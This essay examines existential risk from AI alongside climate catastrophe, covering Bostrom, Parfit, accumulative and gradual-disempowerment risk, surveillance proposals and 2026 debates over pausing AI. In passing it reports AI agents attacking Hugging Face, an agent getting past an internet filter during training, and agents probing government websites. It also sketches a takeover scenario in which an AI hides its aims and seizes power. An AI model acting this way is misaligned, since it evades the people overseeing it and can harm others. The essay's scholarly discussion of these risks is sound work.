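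Worlds end in these myths too, but another world with people of some kind usually follows. The Mbya-Guarani expect their god to scrape away the soil, along with the poison that white people have left there, and then to create the Mbya again but not the whites. The Yanomami shaman Davi Kopenawa expects the sky to fall on everyone once the last shamans are dead, though he allows that another humanity might appear much later. Danowski and Viveiros de Castro say that a final end, with nobody left anywhere, is rare in these traditions, if it exists at all. The myths can't establish whether a final end will happen, but they do show that not everyone who thinks about the end of the world asks Bostrom's question.

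Danowski and Viveiros de Castro say that the prophets of the Singularity expect machines to go on serving human purposes. This is true of Kurzweil, but Vinge wrote in 1993 that the physical extinction of the human race was one possible result. Like Latour, Danowski and Viveiros de Castro treat AI as a dream of escape and leave out the people who fear it.

Danowski and Viveiros de Castro quote one story about a machine with its own ideas, from a novel by David Brin. In it, an AI shows that it is truly intelligent when it abruptly refuses to help make AI more powerful, designs no successor and is content to live. They like the idea that a machine might learn restraint before people do. AI safety researchers would probably welcome the refusal but worry that nobody had been able to overrule it.

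### A species that nobody experiences

Dipesh Chakrabarty, a historian known for his work on colonial India, has long distrusted talk of "humanity" in general. But in a 2009 article, *The Climate of History*, he argued that climate change forces historians to use the word. As Danowski and Viveiros de Castro summarize his reasoning, the history of capitalism explains who burned the coal and oil. But to understand why a few degrees matter so much, historians have to see human beings as one form of life among others, which depends on particular conditions. The warming will also last for tens of thousands of years, continuing after capitalism has ended.

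Chakrabarty argues that nobody experiences being a species. A woman can feel that she is Bengali, a mother or a trade unionist, but she knows that she belongs to *Homo sapiens* only as a learned fact. Climate change therefore calls for a "we" that no one experiences. People share only a sense of catastrophe, which he finally calls a "negative universal history". Danowski and Viveiros de Castro ask whether this would mean that humanity's only common end is its extinction.

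Other critics thought Chakrabarty had conceded too much. He had written that there were no lifeboats for the rich in this crisis, and Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg replied in 2014 that there would be. Danowski and Viveiros de Castro cite an estimate that ninety companies account for two thirds of greenhouse-gas emissions, though most of those emissions come from customers burning the companies' fuel. They agree with Chakrabarty that criticising capitalism isn't enough, but object that he considered only one idea of what a human being is. An Amazonian hunter who treats jaguars as another people, with their own society, has a daily experience of the kinship with other living things that Chakrabarty says is missing.

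This shows that people can feel part of a larger whole without a biologist's idea of the species. But it hardly solves his problem, because dealing with jaguars doesn't make a hunter feel part of the eight billion people whose emissions add up.

Existential-risk researchers need the same "we", and use it more confidently. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent with most of its life ahead. Extinction is the one disaster for which Chakrabarty's remark that there are no lifeboats for the rich would be strictly true. But people probably don't need to feel like a species to act for one. In the 1960s and 1970s, health workers tracked smallpox from village to village until nobody had it. The whole species benefited, though the work only required them to find the next case.

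### What only extinction takes away

The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic defence of treating extinction separately in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to find the biggest difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, but he thought the difference between 99 and 100 per cent was far greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, he argued, and could begin again only if some people survived.

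In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put Parfit's question to members of the public. Most disagreed with him, as he had expected. Many focused on the number of people killed, which is almost as high at 99 per cent as at 100. Far more agreed with Parfit when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences, or told them that the future would be very good. His view is therefore not peculiar to transhumanists, though people may need some reflection, and perhaps some optimism, to reach it.

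Recovery from a catastrophe involves mourning and justice as well as population growth. After the Holocaust, survivors testified, courts tried some of the killers, and in 1948 governments adopted a convention against genocide. Many of those governments later failed to uphold it, but people could condemn them for that. After human extinction, no one would be left to mourn or seek justice.

The argument also doesn't depend on Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks how people would feel if they knew that everyone would die thirty days after their own death. He thinks much of what they do would lose its point, because they write, teach and build on the assumption that others will come after them. Someone who cares about particular worlds has even more reason to accept this, because a language survives only if children learn it,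 and human extinction would also kill the peoples who have survived colonization since 1492.

Danowski and Viveiros de Castro could agree with all of this and still say that a Jurupixuna had no more future than the last human being would have. Parfit's argument shows that extinction is worse than genocide because it takes more from more people, but not that genocide is a lesser kind of harm.

Defenders add that having a special word for one harm doesn't belittle others, and they could point to "genocide" as an example. Under the 1948 convention, killing counts as genocide only if the killers intend to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Most of the Khmer Rouge's killings in Cambodia don't meet this definition, but few people would say that those deaths mattered less.

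Officials act as though the word "genocide" matters. In 1994 the American government avoided using it for the killing in Rwanda, partly because doing so might have obliged the government to act. When people use a term to decide who gets help, whatever the term leaves out gets lower priority. "Existential risk" is such a term, because Bostrom introduced it with an argument for putting these risks first.

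### Tone, definition and priorities

Bostrom's definition of existential risk doesn't depend on his comparison of past catastrophes to ripples or his caption about the Holocaust, so objections to the callousness of those lines concern only his tone. Much of Schuster and Woods's criticism of his lists and invented terms also concerns only tone, though they have a point that a numbered list hides the choices that went into it.

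Schuster and Woods make a similar complaint about the word "existential". Philosophers such as Kierkegaard and Simone de Beauvoir, they point out, used it to write about the lived existence of people who depend on one another and know that they will die. In this sense, a family driven off its land faces an existential risk. Schuster and Woods say they have found nobody in existential-risk research who discusses this older meaning. Researchers could meet the objection by choosing another word.

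Defenders of the existential-risk definition would have more trouble with the part about lost potential. In a 2007 essay, Bostrom described four futures for humanity: extinction, repeated collapse, a plateau and a posthuman condition. He found only the last satisfactory, so even a peaceful and healthy plateau would count as a failure. Schuster and Woods recall the story that Picasso, after seeing the cave paintings at Lascaux, said "We have invented nothing." They ask whether anyone would call that art a plateau beneath our own. A defender could stop counting a plateau as a failure, still count extinction as one, and lose little that Parfit cared about.

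In *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, an interview on the podcast The Good Robot, Schuster and Woods grant that many people in the field now study future threats and human suffering without "this extreme model". They add that lectures and magazine articles for the public mostly still present the original model.

The most serious objection is to "maxipok", the rule Bostrom based on the definition in 2002, which is to maximise the probability that humanity avoids existential disaster. Suppose a government could save a people of one million from certain genocide, but only by raising the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point. By the figures in Bostrom's 2013 paper, that increase would cost a hundred million future lives in expectation, so under maxipok the government should let the million die. Bostrom calls maxipok a rule of thumb and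 says there are other moral aims, so he need not accept this conclusion. But he gives no way to decide when the other aims should take priority. The 1948 Genocide Convention settles this case, at least on paper, because it requires the governments that signed it to prevent genocide regardless of the expected loss of future lives.

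## Sudden event or slow accumulation

In the most familiar account of an AI catastrophe, a system hides its aims and then seizes power, and from that day people no longer decide their own future. Climate change has no such day, because each tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little warming and the harm reaches different places in different decades. Latour could therefore describe climate change as a world war that had already happened without naming any battles.

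The contrast has weakened because some AI researchers now describe a catastrophe without a takeover, and some climate researchers have asked whether warming could lead to extinction or the collapse of civilisation.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Ord treats an existential catastrophe as a "single decisive event" and explicitly excludes a combination of events that is bad in total. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) calls the usual picture of AI risk the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system causes the disaster abruptly. She contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total changes the climate.

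Kasirzadeh bases her account of how this happens on research into systems such as power grids and financial markets. When one power station fails, its load moves to others, which may then fail too. An error in one AI model could likewise pass into other models that use its output. Past some threshold, a small disturbance can abruptly change how the whole system behaves.

She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Forged videos and personalised propaganda have ruined public debate. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Governments watch everybody, and few people trust them. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, nobody believes official announcements, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

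The accumulation story also includes a sudden event, the cyberattack, but unlike a takeover it is fatal only in a society that is already fragile. Ord's word "decisive" needn't mean abrupt either, since a civilisation could pass the point of no return without any obvious event. The two hypotheses therefore differ mainly about causes, and this affects what governments should do. Against a takeover, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced systems, as with nuclear weapons. Against accumulation, she wants many regulators, each watching one sector and sharing what it finds, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system.

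Humanity has survived the collapse of past civilisations. Kasirzadeh answers this objection by arguing that the modern world is far more connected, and that Covid-19 showed how quickly a local crisis becomes a global one. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but world output passed its pre-pandemic level in 2021, so the example doesn't show that a collapse would be permanent. That is the part of her hypothesis that most needs support.

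Kasirzadeh's idea is more useful for connecting two groups of researchers who tend to dismiss each other. In 2023 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in an interview that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a critic of biased and careless AI, were not "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, some of the harms that researchers like Gebru study could be early stages of the disaster that Hinton fears.

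### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) go further in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that a catastrophe could happen without a final shock. They think people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system plotting against them.

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people mainly because they need them, a less visible reason than people's power to vote, strike, or stop buying from a company. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the American economy, and wages have made up about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Even harmful ideologies have depended on living followers, so one that destroyed its followers tended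 to disappear with them.

AI could remove the need for human labor. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. If AI systems come to do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, people will have far less work to move to. Firms that keep humans in charge will lose business to firms that don't. Employers also pay taxes on workers and must follow safety rules, while few of these taxes and rules apply to software. Once people expect a job to disappear, they stop training for it, which makes it disappear sooner.

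In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first, then collapse before machines have taken over the last tasks, so the early years might look like good news.

Each loss then makes the next one easier. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to lobby against restrictions and change public attitudes. A government might respond by taxing AI and paying everybody an income. That would support people, but the government would no longer need them as taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because it would repair the economy by making people rely entirely on the state's goodwill. AI would also replace the police officers and soldiers who might have sided with protesters, and countries that held back from adopting AI would fall behind those that didn't.

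Kulveit and colleagues' best evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can ignore their citizens because they hardly tax them. The evidence is mixed. Norway has grown rich on oil since the 1970s and remains one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it was a democracy before it found the oil. Many countries also treat pensioners well, though their governments no longer need pensioners' labour. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norwegians and pensioners still live among workers and soldiers whom the state does need. No society has yet tried doing without those workers and soldiers, so nobody knows whether laws and habits would still protect people if one did.

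Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be comfortable, even rich, but have no real say. They compare human culture in that world to Indigenous cultures in North America today, which they describe as lively but marginal. The comparison is odd for a gradual process, because those cultures became marginal through conquest. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can no longer afford necessities, which could end in extinction.

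Existential-risk studies have included gradual scenarios since at least 2002, when Bostrom listed a slow evolution that wears away humanity's core values as one of his "whimpers". Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50 per cent chance that people would gradually hand over the Earth to machines and die out as a result.

Preventing gradual loss of control is unlike preventing a takeover. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes it as an unintended risk with no single agent or defining event, so most of the protection has to come after companies have released their systems. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxes on AI revenue, mandatory human oversight of important decisions, and better democratic procedures. They admit that the more such rules cost, the more reason companies will have to evade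 them, and that "no one has a concrete plausible plan".

### Resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences welcomes both papers' attention to politics and the economy, but complains that they include only the feedback that makes things worse. As a result, Jedlička argues, the society they describe slides towards disaster and hardly anybody fights back.

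Workers have often resisted new technology. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly over AI, and won rules on its use. Jedlička points out that the workers AI displaces will often be highly trained, and may organise better than weavers could. He expects a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the industry, and a movement against it. He doubts the outcome would be the same everywhere, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI and protect workers so differently.

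Jedlička coins the term "social singularity" for the point at which expecting superhuman AI changes society enough to redirect the technology, before any such machine exists. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and a forecast can prevent what it predicts by frightening people into action, as in Dupuy's example of Jonah, whose prophecy led Nineveh to repent and be spared.

His charge is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for local recoveries and says that society's capacity to correct itself diminishes, which implies that it has some to begin with. In her account, citizens resist surveillance, but governments respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues also consider revolt, and expect AI to help governments predict and suppress it. The example of the Luddites fits their argument as well as it fits Jedlička's, because the British government sent thousands of soldiers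 against them and the machines stayed.

Jedlička's argument is strongest for the early years, when employers still need workers and a strike can hurt them. But wages may be rising then, and most people won't revolt while they are being paid more. By the time wages collapse, employers may no longer need the people who would strike. Latour asked whether people would act on warnings about the climate before they felt the harm. The same question applies here, and the climate record isn't encouraging. Jedlička allows that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power.

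### Climate Endgame

While these AI researchers were moving away from accounts that depended on a sudden event, a group of climate researchers had begun to consider one. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) asked scientists to study how climate change might lead to worldwide collapse or human extinction. Their co-authors included Rockström, who had proposed the planetary boundaries, and a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom had founded.

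Kemp and colleagues didn't claim that extinction was likely. Like Ord, they thought warming could help bring on other disasters, such as a war. It could also cause food shortages, debt and political unrest in many countries at once, so that systems that normally support one another fail together. And it could leave people too weak to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war.

"Climate Endgame", a 2022 paper, proposed four subjects for research: whether climate change could cause a mass extinction of species, how it might kill people in very large numbers, how easily societies would break down under the strain, and how to combine all this with other global dangers in one assessment. It also called for agreed definitions. For example, it defined a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population within years or decades, together with severe disruption of systems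 such as food supply. This approach brought discussion of climate change much closer to the vocabulary of existential risk.

Replies followed within months in the same journal. In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) agreed that people should study such scenarios, but objected that researchers and the public already gave catastrophe a great deal of attention, citing the heavy use of RCP8.5, a scenario with extremely high emissions. In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) maintained that the risks were "neglected, plausible, and safe to study".

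Both sides could be right about what scientists had been studying. A researcher who uses RCP8.5 to estimate wheat yields in 2100 is studying an extreme climate, but not what happens when several governments ban food exports in the same year. Many more researchers had studied extreme climates than simultaneous export bans.

Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, also accepted the need for the research, but feared that it would make climate change look unsolvable and leave people hopeless. They wanted communities to help find solutions that suited them. Kemp's team answered in *Reply to Bhowmik et al* (2022) that democratic action and the study of extreme risks do not conflict. This is plausible, since a town can build flood defences while researchers estimate the worst flood it might face.

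The next year two ecologists, Peñuelas and Nogué (2023), took up the call in *Catastrophic climate change and the collapse of human societies*. They attributed the neglect to the difficulty of realistic assessments, the habit of measuring everything against the Paris goal of less than 2 degrees, and scientists' wish not to seem alarmist. Kemp and colleagues had suggested that the IPCC write a special report on catastrophic climate change, but the only special report in its current round of work is about cities.

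### Planet-centred AI

Kulveit and colleagues note that a society can drift away from what people want while every AI system does its job correctly. María Pérez-Ortiz, a computer scientist at University College London, applies a similar idea to the Earth. In her 2026 conference paper, *Position*, she argues that AI safety researchers mainly ask whether a system does what people intended and stays under control. She worries that well-aligned systems, which pass this test, can still make existing crises worse.

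She wants "planet-centred" AI. Before building a system for a problem such as protecting wildlife, developers would map the people, land and institutions it will affect and write down how it is supposed to help. They would compare the system with simpler methods and with using no AI, then watch its wider effects and be ready to withdraw it. She doesn't ask for this when ordinary methods will do, as in turning a wind farm's turbines to catch more wind, which has a clear goal and a measurable result.

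Her best example is the self-driving car. She cites an estimate that automation cuts a car's operating emissions by 21 per cent on average. But if travelling becomes easier, people travel more, and empty cars drive around between passengers. About 27 per cent more driving would cancel the saving. She cites estimates of extra driving from 2 to 47 per cent, so the net effect could be anything from a 19 per cent fall in driving emissions to a 16 per cent rise. When the study behind the 21 per cent figure also counted manufacturing, extra driving and new infrastructure, it put the emissions of self-driving electric cars about 8 per cent above those of ordinary electric cars.

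So a car that does exactly what its passengers want can add to global warming, though these figures don't show that it will. Some of her other examples fit less well. She cites an audit of Twitter, now X, which found that its ranking system spread hostile political posts that users didn't prefer. That system was optimizing for a poor proxy for what people wanted, which is an ordinary alignment problem.

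Pérez-Ortiz also makes a more general claim, which she calls falsifiable, that in complex and contested problems, AI systems built for efficiency or narrow goals "are more likely to exacerbate systemic instability than to mitigate it". Her paper gives examples of harm but doesn't count cases. The closest thing to a count that she cites points the other way. It found that AI might help with 79 per cent of the targets in the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals and hinder 35 per cent, with some targets in both groups. She objects that it assessed the targets one at a time, although progress on one may undermine another. That is a fair reason not to treat the count as refuting her claim, but the count doesn't support her claim either.

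She proposes comparing planet-centred systems with ordinary ones to see which do better, but this would not settle the matter either. If planet-centred systems did better, that would be a good reason to build them, though ordinary systems might still do more good than harm.

It also matters whose wishes an AI must follow to count as "aligned". An AI that helps an oil company find more oil is well aligned with the company, but it makes climate change worse. A safety researcher who wants AI to serve humanity as a whole could say that it was never aligned. Pérez-Ortiz is right about alignment in the first sense, which developers can most easily test.

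### Latour, Stengers and the end state

These gradual accounts sound much like Latour and Stengers. Nobody intends the disaster, and people bring it about by doing what their position seems to require. Stengers's barbarism arrives as people accept one intolerable thing after another because there is supposedly no choice. When Kulveit and colleagues say that those who resist automation will lose out to those who don't, they are describing what she and Pignarre call an infernal alternative. They treat it as a mechanism, while Stengers would ask who had made it so hard to refuse. Jedlička's interest in strikes and revolts is closer to her approach.

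They also start from different views of the present. Kulveit and colleagues consider today's economies and states fairly well aligned with what people want, though they say they aren't claiming these systems are just. Latour traced European prosperity to coal and colonies, and Stengers thought governments were already managing the public on behalf of growth. Neither would accept that a mostly satisfactory world is now in danger of going wrong.

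The accounts differ even more about the end point. Kasirzadeh treats smaller harms as part of an existential risk because they might add up to an unrecoverable collapse. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a permanent loss of human influence, and Kemp and colleagues measure catastrophe by the number of deaths. If automation ruined millions of lives and several democracies over thirty years, and people then slowly repaired the damage, humanity would have avoided an existential catastrophe by these definitions. For Stengers, the barbarism would already have happened. She also thinks nobody will ever be able to declare the problem of Gaia solved, so her account has no final state against which to measure the losses.

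Accumulative risk therefore only resembles what Latour and Stengers described. Its proponents have dropped the sudden takeover but kept Bostrom's concern with what people can never undo. This gives them a reason to deal first with the losses hardest to reverse, and it lets them say what would show they were wrong. But they must be able to recognise the end state as it approaches. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of income that goes to workers, the share of major business decisions that AI systems make, and how hard laws have become for people to understand. They concede that nobody has an outside standard for measuring how well many institutions serve people now.

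## Who should decide what is done

Kulveit and colleagues suggest things to measure, but someone would have to choose the measures and decide what to do when the results looked bad. Existential-risk researchers have mostly imagined experts who rank the dangers and governments that act on the ranking. Stengers wants the people who will live with a technology to ask their own questions about it, as citizens' juries did about genetically modified crops. Companies and states have kept building AI and tried to manage the harm as it appears.

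Experts have had some influence. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research organisation, collected signatures for a statement that placed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) report that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament that September. The centre also helped to draft a Californian bill that would have required safety tests and made AI companies liable for harm, but the governor vetoed it. Bareis and colleagues think that such warnings distract lawmakers from present problems, such as dependence on a few large companies. They also credit the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to bring fears of extinction into American policy, which is odd because he is a well-known opponent of those fears.

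In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare a manifesto by Andreessen with texts by two organisations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects a superintelligence to wipe out humanity, and wants governments to halt AI development or control it strictly. The Distributed AI Research Institute wants technology that communities help to design and are free to refuse. Andreessen wants neither, because he thinks regulation holds back progress. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three camps treat the course of AI as fixed and so narrow the options that governments consider. This describes the two organisations poorly, since an organisation that demands a halt or a right to refuse must believe that people can still choose.

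### The vulnerable world

Bostrom makes the most far-reaching argument for strong government action in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one so far through luck.

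Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Governments couldn't have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have found it, and they couldn't have removed all the glass. Some people would have destroyed cities, even if only to see what would happen.

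Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no authority can reliably settle the most serious conflicts between states, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

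Reducing the number of would-be destroyers lowers the risk of civilisational devastation only a little. Suppose there are 8,000, about one person in a million. Nobody knows how many it would take to devastate civilisation, because that depends on the weapon. If the number needed is equally likely to fall between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on, the risk grows with the logarithm of the number of would-be destroyers. Halving them to 4,000 then cuts the risk by log 2 ÷ log 8,000, or about 8 per cent. Bostrom suggests a reduction of 5 to 10 per cent.

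He concludes that only extremely effective policing within states and strong global governance offer general protection. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag", a collar fitted with cameras and microphones. AI software analyses the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can send police or a drone. At $140 a person, he says, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output a year. He compares a country that refused to take part because it valued privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates, and says other countries would have grounds for complaint.

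Bostrom recommends watching individuals only for some dangers. If global warming were much worse than it is, he thinks the world would need an authority that could make every country cut its emissions. But that authority wouldn't need to watch individuals, because emissions take time to build up and governments can punish polluters afterwards.

He also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government in the wrong hands might never allow anyone to replace it. He offers no overall verdict, but notes that a surveillance system would take years to build, while the warning of a black ball might come only days or hours ahead, so governments might have to build the system first and keep it on standby. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an early version of the paper, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this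 way and warns against relying too much on governance.

At present, the argument for watching everybody fits engineered diseases better than it fits AI. Only a few companies can train the strongest models, and they need enormous data centres, so a government could watch those companies and leave everyone else alone. The argument for watching individuals would apply to AI too if people could run equally dangerous systems at home.

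### Response risk

Cremer and Kemp use "response risk" for the danger that measures against a catastrophe will themselves do serious harm. The idea is standard in climate research, and the IPCC includes it in its account of risk. Cremer and Kemp think existential-risk researchers have neglected it. They also think Bostrom's paper shows why it matters, since an aspiring autocrat could use the paper to justify permanent surveillance.

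Their evidence is mostly about emergency powers. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it later underpinned much of the surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed. They call this habit of turning to emergency powers the "Stomp Reflex". Nuclear weapons are their best example, because people did regard them as a threat to civilisation. The American response gave the president alone the power to launch them, and made government much more secretive without clearly making anyone safer. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments had more emergency powers, even after the researchers allowed for the size of the disaster. That evidence is weaker, because countries with such powers may differ from others in ways the study missed.

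Cremer and Kemp add that the groups that create the greatest dangers, such as armed forces and large technology firms, often control surveillance too. The Hugging Face attack strengthens this point, because OpenAI took days to learn what its own agents were doing, and a panopticon would give AI systems a view into every home.

Cremer and Kemp also object to who does the ranking. The main research centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors pay for much of the work. The values behind the original approach are also unusual. They combine transhumanism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, and the priority of the far future. In a survey of philosophers, fewer than a quarter accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes the view about total well-being. Cremer and Kemp grant that an unpopular view can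 be correct, but they argue that a small group with unusual values shouldn't decide which risks everyone else has to run.

Cremer and Kemp also accuse the field of technological determinism, the belief that people can't stop a technology from arriving. They argue that researchers such as Bostrom and Ord leave humanity with two bad options. People can develop dangerous technologies and accept the surveillance this requires, or give them up and lose humanity's potential, which also counts as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp would rather consider bans and moratoriums and let citizens' assemblies judge the proposals. As evidence that bans can work, they cite the 1976 treaty against weather modification in war, which the United States had attempted in Vietnam. The precedent is modest, because the results had been doubtful and governments gave up little.

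Defenders of the field have some good answers. Cremer and Kemp call mass surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution", but he says he isn't weighing the arguments for and against it. He also favours giving up some research, such as work on bioweapons and on cheaper ways to enrich uranium. The charge of determinism doesn't apply to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt. A ban also carries response risk, because somebody has to inspect laboratories and punish violators, and a worldwide ban on advanced AI would need some of the global authority that worries Cremer and Kemp.

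The hardest question is whether the public would restrain its rulers. Cremer and Kemp say that democracies prevent famines and fight fewer wars, and that citizens' assemblies on climate have recommended bolder action than governments take. They also rely on the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page's argument that a diverse group can solve problems better than a group of the best individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson later objected that their theorem shows much less than people claim. Elected US senators passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1, and Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, many people would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

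Cremer and Kemp could reply that they want people to deliberate calmly and in advance. This answers the usual objection that assemblies are too slow, because Bostrom's system would take years to build, and governments could use that time to ask people whether they wanted it.

### Pauses, letters and an accord

At the beginning of 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thought a slowdown was not feasible. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him describing the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei recommended voluntary steps by companies together with laws that intervened "as surgically as possible". He argued that stopping was untenable because authoritarian countries would continue.

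In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The promise was voluntary, so Anthropic could withdraw it without anyone else's consent.

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". That day akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories and counted 1,134, of whom 267 were anonymous. The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories wanted to be able to slow down if necessary,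 but did not ask for an immediate pause (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

Amodei signed too, and the blogger thezvi writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), every signatory worked at a company building frontier models. The letter is hard to dismiss because the signatories know the systems and earn their living from them, but this also means that people who would be affected by the systems without helping to build them had no part in it.

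OpenAI itself decided on both the two-week pause after the Hugging Face attack and the broader one it announced in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) traces the broader pause to an agent that got past an internet filter during training on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, September 2026) links it to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had better safeguards, so the company itself judges whether that condition is met.

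By then Amodei had changed his mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two reasons. AI systems were starting to help build their successors, and he feared that within six to twelve months, agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought even one or two extra years would greatly reduce the danger.

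Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

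Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Elon Musk agreed with Amodei, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold back new capabilities from release. Anthropic had also begun preparing to go public, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out, so investors had an interest in the argument too.

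A citizens' jury could have asked useful questions about the evaluators, such as who would choose them and whether anyone would have to stop if they found something alarming. Stengers's rule that the company should pay for monitoring but not organise it would make sense here too.

Governments responded less warmly. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary, and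 no court can enforce it. Its parties include the companies it is meant to restrain, but not Congress or the public.

None of these decisions went to a vote or a citizens' assembly. They also complicate Cremer and Kemp's hopes for democracy, because the unelected executives asked the elected president to slow down and he refused. An election isn't the kind of deliberation Cremer and Kemp have in mind, and few people vote mainly on AI. But a citizens' assembly that wanted a pause would still have had to persuade the same president.

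In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He also rejected treating AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends on what people do. Ord would partly agree, since he assumed in his own estimate that people would respond to the danger. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that careful management can make the risks very small and thinks even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate.

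### "If we stop, others will build it"

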